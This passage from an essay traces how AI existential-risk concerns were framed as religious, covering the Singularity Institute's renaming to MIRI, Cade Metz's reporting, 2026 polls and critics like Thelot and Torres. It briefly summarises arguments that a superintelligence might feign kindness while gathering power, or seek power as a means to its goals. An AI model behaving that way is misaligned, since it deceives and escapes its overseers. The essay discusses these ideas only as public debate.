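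Part of the later growth came from new spokesmen. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traced how famous scientists and entrepreneurs publicly presented AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. Galanos acknowledged that they were distinguished in their own fields but questioned their knowledge of AI. Markoff's articles illustrate the change. In 2009 the worried technologist he named was Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015), the worried people were Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and Gates said he didn't understand "why some people are not concerned".

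This partly supports the idea that the spokesman matters. If Hawking's standing as a physicist could draw attention to AI risk, Kurzweil's reputation could plausibly have made the same risk look silly. But AI was also improving quickly in those years, so the attention can't all be due to the new spokesmen. Galanos also studied what the commentators did, not what their audiences believed.

### Films, feeble machines and few readers

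Even without the Summits, other things would have made people dismiss the danger. The *Terminator* films, for example, gave people a picture of it and a reason to laugh at it. But in October 2026, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, used *Terminator* to explain people's fears to a reporter. "People relate to that," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). His chief worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Presumably *Terminator* seemed a silly comparison in 2009 and a natural one in 2026 because AI had changed.

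Warnings about superintelligence would have sounded remote even without the religious comparison, because AI was still weak. During the Summits, people knew AI mostly from chess programs, search engines and automated phone lines, and many experts thought the field was moving slowly.

People had also neglected the subject for decades before reporters first heard of the Institute in 2006, so coverage of the Summits can't explain that earlier neglect. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, cite a 1951 warning by the computing pioneer Alan Turing that people should expect machines eventually to "take control". They write that academics gave such worries little attention for many years afterwards. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, also start their history of the field with Turing.

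Finally, few people may have been paying attention, as Pew's survey on ageing suggests. By contrast, 69 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

### Seventy-three percent

The coverage did not leave the public permanently unwilling to worry about AI risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported on 30 September 2026 that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. Only 11 percent were not concerned at all.

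The question's wording makes it easy to express concern. According to Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, it asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned about it. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own, which had been the Institute's main worry.

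Stricter questions produce smaller numbers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October, in which 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from late May to early June. About 27 percent thought AI would likely cause human extinction, but 6 percent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. By Jain's figures, only about 2 percent of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high. The title is unfair to the others who thought extinction likely, since they may care a great deal about it and still care more about prices or health care.

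Even a third or a quarter of the country is a lot of people to hold a view that reporters once treated as eccentric. Concern has also risen quickly. Roser noted that in 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one, and that by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. The articles on the Summits can't explain the change, because they were the same in both years. By 2026, AI had become much more capable and the warnings about it much louder.

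The coverage may still have delayed public concern about AI. Perhaps people would have started to worry in 2011 if Time had put Anna Salamon on its cover. The polls contain one faint hint of a lasting effect. The Los Angeles Times reported that people under 30 were more concerned about AI than people over 60. Nobody under 30 in October 2026 was older than 14 when Time's cover appeared, whereas the older group could easily have read the story and dismissed it. But the young differ from the old in many other ways, including how much of their working lives AI might affect.

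### What would show cause

An experiment could test whether the association can make readers dismiss the risk. Researchers would give each reader one of two articles at random, both with the same explanation of why a machine with the wrong goals might harm people. One version would add Kurzweil's pills, uploaded minds and a headline about the Rapture. Afterwards, everyone would estimate how likely the harm was. The researchers would need about 1,600 readers for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points in the share who took it seriously. Readers in 2026 already have opinions about AI, so it would be better to invent an unfamiliar danger and attach the same promises to it. A positive result would show that such coverage can have this effect, but it would not establish that the Summit coverage did.

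To establish what happened at the time, historians would need records of decisions. A grant officer's note or an editor's email that cited Kurzweil or the Rapture as the reason for rejecting work on AI risk would be better evidence than Horgan's admission, which he wrote from memory years later. With several such documents from different institutions, historians could make a serious case that the coverage swayed people with money and influence, though not that it swayed the public.

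Fast and Horvitz's collection could help answer the smaller question of whether journalists were more dismissive of AI risk when the same article mentioned immortality. Someone could read the 231 paragraphs on loss of control with the articles around them, and note which articles also mention Kurzweil or life extension and whether the writer took the danger seriously. If those writers were consistently more dismissive, the claim would have its first numerical support, at least for journalists at one newspaper.

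## Did the religious image outlast the Summits?

In the winter of 2012 to 2013, the Singularity Institute sold the Summit and dropped the word "singularity" from its name, a decision that the press coverage might have prompted. Its staff published their reasons.

### Leaving the word behind

The discussion began before the sale. In a 2012 LessWrong post, *Suggest alternate names for the Singularity*, someone at the Institute wrote that a potential supporter had sent the Institute's short summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher apparently noticed the word "Singularity", ignored the summary and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, which the summary did not mention. The writer also had a friend in Britain who never used the word when he talked about AI risk, because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental".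 The writer blamed the success of *The Singularity Is Near* for this and asked readers for other names, but did not expect the Institute to change its name within a year.

"Center for AI Safety" seemed the favourite. One reader had seen a prestigious academic dismiss the Institute out of hand because of its name. Another warned that explaining the different meanings of "singularity" only made matters worse, since outsiders could take it for "internal doctrinal squabbling". A sceptical reader asked whether anybody had rigorous evidence, but they had only anecdotes. These anecdotes come closest to records of people rejecting the Institute's work because of an association. Each concerned Kurzweil's forecasts or the name itself, and none involved the Rapture or a newspaper article.

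Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had bought the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's brand and web address. It planned a larger conference to match its courses, which ranged from energy to entrepreneurship. It also named Kurzweil, its chancellor, and Peter Thiel as the Summit's founders, leaving out Tyler Emerson. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, said in the release that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that the Institute would choose a new name to prevent confusion between the two organisations.

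Two weeks later, the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gave the same reason, "to reduce brand confusion". Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute had spent twelve years mostly on building a movement and could now turn to research. Although the conference had rarely got Friendly AI into the newspapers, most of the money from its sale was to go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

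On 30 January MIRI (2013) announced its present name, again to avoid confusion with the university. Its market research had found that researchers might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan", so the staff chose one as general as a university department's. This is the closest they came to admitting that the old name embarrassed people. None of the three announcements mentions press coverage, ridicule or religion. That silence is only weak evidence that the coverage played no part, because an organisation that has just sold a brand has little reason to criticise it publicly.

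Supporters were blunter in the comments under *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*. One was glad to lose the old name's "weird initial associations". Another, who agreed with much of what Kurzweil said, had always found "Singularity" too close to "Immanentizing the Eschaton", a phrase for trying to build heaven on earth. A third, who had apparently spoken to reporters for the Institute, wrote that almost everybody confused it with Singularity University, including "almost every press person". Reporters' confusion was therefore probably one reason for the new name, though it is unclear whether their jokes were another.

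Nick Bostrom, who was on the programme of the first Summit, avoided the word "singularity" partly because of its religious overtones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that people had used it confusedly in many senses, and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Millenarians expect a sudden upheaval and then a perfect age. Bostrom was writing about danger, so a word that made readers think of paradise was unhelpful. He used "intelligence explosion" instead and told readers that his case did not depend on growth curves. He also quoted Good's sentence about the last invention in full, including the condition that *Time* had left out.

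### Metz and the "near-religious" fear

The comparison to religion continued after Bostrom changed the vocabulary. On 4 August 2025 The New York Times published "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion" by Cade Metz, about the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong. Metz described their Berkeley campus, Lighthaven, and their winter gathering, the Secular Solstice, and wrote of their "near-religious concerns about A.I." In an audio commentary he called the belief that AI would soon match the human brain "an argument based on faith".

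Eight days later, Zack Davis, who had met Michael Vassar at a gathering after the 2008 Summit, questioned Metz on the record. He published the transcript under his initials, ZMD, as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. Davis asked why Metz had not simply written "their concerns about AI". Metz answered that he wrote for laypeople and that members of the community used stronger language themselves. He said nobody knew how to get from present technology to a machine that could destroy humanity, so on some level the argument required "a leap of faith".

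Davis replied that an uncertain argument is different from faith. He cited METR, a group that evaluates AI models and had found that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz pointed out that trends sometimes stop, and that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down. Davis said he would have been happy to read exactly that in the article. (The trend did not stop in the following year, and by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.) Metz's points were reasons to doubt the forecast, but they did not show that anybody believed it on faith.

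Davis then brought up Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Metz had broken the story of his departure. Hinton's own impression was that the existential threat was above 50 percent, and Davis said he clearly had not got the idea from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz answered that many of Hinton's former students disagreed with him. Their disagreement is relevant to whether Hinton is right, but it doesn't explain how the fear can be one community's creed when a leading scientist outside that community shares it.

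Not everyone thought the wording did harm. One commenter under the interview suggested that "near-religious" sounds like an insult mainly to people with a low opinion of religion. Many Times readers are religious, and they might take the word to mean that the concern is urgent and morally demanding.

On 20 August Davis emailed Metz about the book Metz was writing on the ideology that had influenced the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked why the book was about Yudkowsky's influence and not Kurzweil's. Davis said that Kurzweil's work suited the religious angle much better but had not caught on in the same way, and that nobody had heard of the Singularity Summit since the university bought it. He thought that people in Silicon Valley, who were fluent in the language of science, had found Yudkowsky's philosophy of reasoning credible in its own right, whereas promises of immortality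 and nanotechnology lacked that credibility, even if they eventually came true.

Davis had made the comparison himself. At 17 he wrote in his diary that dreams of a technological utopia were much like "religious stories of salvation", only more plausible. By 2025 he considered the comparison the educated layman's default reaction to Kurzweil. He suspected that Yudkowsky had written the Sequences, the essays that gave rise to the rationalists, because he first had to get people past that reaction. Davis wrote that the rationalists put AI risk in the same class as global warming or an asteroid strike, whether or not Metz believed them.

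Davis's question is a good test of the religious explanation, because if people had joined for consolation, Kurzweil should have attracted more of them, since he offered more of it. But Davis was asking about the people who built the AI companies. Among the general public, Kurzweil was far better known than Yudkowsky for years, as Time's cover suggests. A good argument also doesn't rule out other attractions, and a community that holds its own solstice celebration evidently offers its members more than arguments.

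Vassar offered a less flattering explanation when he met both men on 2 October. He said that Kurzweil's predictions had sounded ridiculous and had since come true, while Yudkowsky had become "the big name" without a similar record. He speculated that the market for apocalyptic warnings had grown faster than the credit people get for correct predictions. Vassar had run the Singularity Institute and still shared Yudkowsky's fears, so he was not looking for a reason to dismiss them. If he was right, Yudkowsky owed some of his fame to the appeal of apocalyptic warnings, which is closer to Metz's view than to Davis's. Metz had replied to Davis's email the next morning that other positions were "worth representing, too".

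### Too powerful to laugh at

In October 2025 Horgan wrote that it was "no longer enough to smirk" at the singularity. In 2008 he had thought it a harmless cult for techies, but now it scared him for two reasons, "ChatGPT and Trump". ChatGPT had surprised him. Some of the richest men in the world, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, had also taken up some version of the singularity, and they had grown close to a president who was cutting regulation of AI.

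Horgan still called it a cult, but his new complaints did not depend on what these men believed about immortality. Altman had said that climate change would not be particularly hard to address once there was a powerful superintelligence, and Horgan replied that the data centres needed to build one were making climate change worse. He also blamed AI for inequality, surveillance and an arms race. He did not discuss the warning that an AI might destroy humanity through goals of its own. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good, has supplied money and recruits for work on AI risk, and Horgan dismissed it as "intellectual cover" for greedy men. James O'Sullivan made the charge about power more sharply in December. According to the summary of his *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), tech "prophets" present godlike machines as inevitable and themselves as the only people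 who can make them safe.

Horgan recommended *More Everything Forever* (2025) by Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, who examines whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonies are possible and whether anyone should want them. Farrell (2025) noted in a review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, that Becker begins with Yudkowsky. Lev Grossman's Time cover story, fourteen years earlier, had not named Yudkowsky. Becker introduces him through his hopes for humanity, including perfect health and immortality. Yudkowsky does hold those hopes, so this is fair, but they also make the religious image easier to apply to him than to someone who shared only his fears.

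### An old script for a new fear

Robert Geraci had compared Kurzweil and Moravec with ancient apocalypses point by point. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, did the same for the people who warn that AI could cause human extinction, now widely known as "doomers". Ruby Thelot found six stages in end-times stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a crisis that threatens humanity's survival, a rescue and a perfect age. In the AI version, people have flawed bodies and minds, and technologists prophesy that AI will free them. Machines then take people's jobs, and a superintelligence with the wrong values threatens everyone until a few researchers give it the right ones. An age of plenty follows. The superintelligence plays the Antichrist, since it may feign kindness while it gathers power. Only people with access to the right tools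 will join what Thelot called the "Techno-Rapture".

Thelot concluded that because of these similarities the warnings were "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as a sign of repressed ancient anxieties. But the parallel depends on combining two groups, as Hamdan Azhar had done at the last Summit. The prophecy and the perfect age come from optimists, while the threat comes from doomers. Thelot wrote that the catastrophe in both stories is "necessary for the arrival of paradise", yet the doomers want to prevent the catastrophe and expect nobody to survive it. Thelot's own example of a worldly rescue is scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second, so planetary defence also fits the pattern. That would be a poor reason for governments to ignore asteroids.

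In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, mentioned in passing that people often call the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". He mainly criticised effective altruism and existential risk studies, the academic field concerned with threats to human survival. In 2002 Bostrom had defined existential risk to include a failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. Grba objected that under this definition, a fair and sustainable civilisation that made no major technological progress would count as a disaster alongside nuclear holocaust. Someone who counts the loss of paradise as a catastrophe must be expecting paradise, so the definition is better evidence of a utopian strain in Bostrom's thinking than any nickname.

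Grba's case against the danger itself is weaker. He saw no reason why a program built to pursue a fixed goal would define domination and adopt it as its "ultimate purpose", but in Omohundro's argument a machine seeks power only as a means to its goal.

Grba raised different objections to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who fears that AI systems will become very good at pursuing the objectives people give them while disregarding everything else people care about. He complained that Russell treated all humans as having the same interests and overlooked the harmful systems already in use. Grba blamed a "techno-utopian slant" for weaknesses in all this writing, but a critic could make both complaints about someone who had no wish to live for ever.

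### Cults on every side

The word "singularity" came back in 2026, without the Institute. In January Elon Musk posted that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*, and Altman later spoke of it on a podcast. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who spoke at the 2009 Summit, objected that neither had defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he went through its meanings, much as Yudkowsky had in 2007, and concluded that AI had not reached a singularity in any of them.

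The religious insult became much more serious that April, after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's San Francisco home. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who had cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. The same day, Andreessen, a venture capitalist who favours rapid AI development, blamed the "apocalypse cult" and posted a photograph of Charles Manson, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Most advocates of AI safety condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". The older joke had made Singularitarians look foolish, but Andreessen held them morally and legally responsible for violence. Six months earlier, Horgan had listed Andreessen himself among the billionaires drawn to the singularity.

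Émile Torres, a philosopher, thinks both camps belong to one religion. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Torres told Religion News Service that the singularity echoes the Rapture, that fears of an AI apocalypse recall the Last Judgment, and that freezing the dead offers a kind of resurrection. Torres left an evangelical upbringing for transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole", and later became an "ardent apostate" from that too. This experience is good evidence of why Torres believed in transhumanism, but other people may have had other reasons.

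Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain, also wrote a book on technology as a religion. His teacher, the atheist rabbi Sherwin Wine, used to joke about God, "I never said there wouldn't be one in the future." Epstein retold the joke in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objected to grouping Andreessen with advocates of AI safety. Brennan said Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many advocates of AI safety think it could kill everyone or turn people into immortal "superbeings". Brennan also rejected Torres's claim that Yudkowsky favours human extinction, calling him one of the most anti-death people they had ever met. These are good reasons to distinguish the two camps, but they also confirm that many in Brennan's own camp both hope for immortality and fear extinction, as Vassar had told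 The Independent in 2010. Brennan conceded some likeness to religion too, since "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran". Someone like Hinton, who came to share the fear from outside the subculture, is a stronger counterexample to Torres than anyone within it.

Some critics used religious vocabulary for objections that were not about religion. The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), said in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* that he had believed Yudkowsky's account of sudden runaway AI until his company began shipping a device about as complicated as a mobile phone. He learned that suppliers send the wrong part, chips warp in the oven, a factory needs three months to make a chip and a boat from China takes three weeks. He argued that more intelligence would speed up none of this. He still expected machines, or some hybrid, to succeed humanity in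 the long run, so he disagreed with Yudkowsky largely about speed.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, had made much the same objection in a 2008 blog post. He argued, without mentioning heaven, that research has to wait for processes such as cell metabolism, which cannot be rushed. In the newsletter that announced the Summit's sale, the Singularity Institute called his post one of the most substantive critiques by a prominent intellectual. Its media director, Michael Anissimov, did not mention heaven either. He replied that a smarter mind would need fewer experiments and could run many of them at once.

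Kelly was also using religious language by September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that the industry was racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". That week, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) included a conversation in which Kelly said, "There is something to 'the rapture of the nerds'". Kelly complained that people expected AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone, with "nothing in between". MacLeod's heroine had used the phrase only for people who hoped to escape their bodies, but Kelly also applied it to people who feared extinction. Nils Gilman traced the phrase to Doctorow and Stross's novel, which appeared fourteen years after MacLeod's.

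Gilman took his title from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to bring about the Last Judgment in this world. One of MIRI's supporters had used the same phrase in 2013 to explain his dislike of the word "Singularity". Gilman thought the heads of the AI companies saw themselves as a "small caste of initiates" overseeing the end, whether they promised abundance or extinction. That may describe some of them, but it fits Coxon badly, since he quit. Gilman also reported a simpler explanation from Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher: people who fear the technology keep building it because they expect competitors to build it if they stop.

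Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, placing the fear of AI in a series with fears of nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, none of which has yet destroyed civilisation. The writer found the psychological effects on believers "remarkably similar" to those of medieval millenarian movements. But millenarians expected Christ to turn society into a permanent utopia, while modern alarmists expect technology to destroy it. The writer added that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately from the pattern.

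In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, M. F. Robbins (2026) recalled that in 1009 King Æthelred ordered three days of fasting and prayer against a Viking army, which went on to burn Oxford. Five years later the Archbishop of York preached that the world was "nearing the end". Robbins thought elites were again obsessed with the apocalypse while most people had bigger problems. By contrast, Vassar had told Metz that cab drivers and shop workers saw the danger more readily than educated people did. The 2026 polls partly support both views, since many people fear extinction but few rank AI as a top issue.
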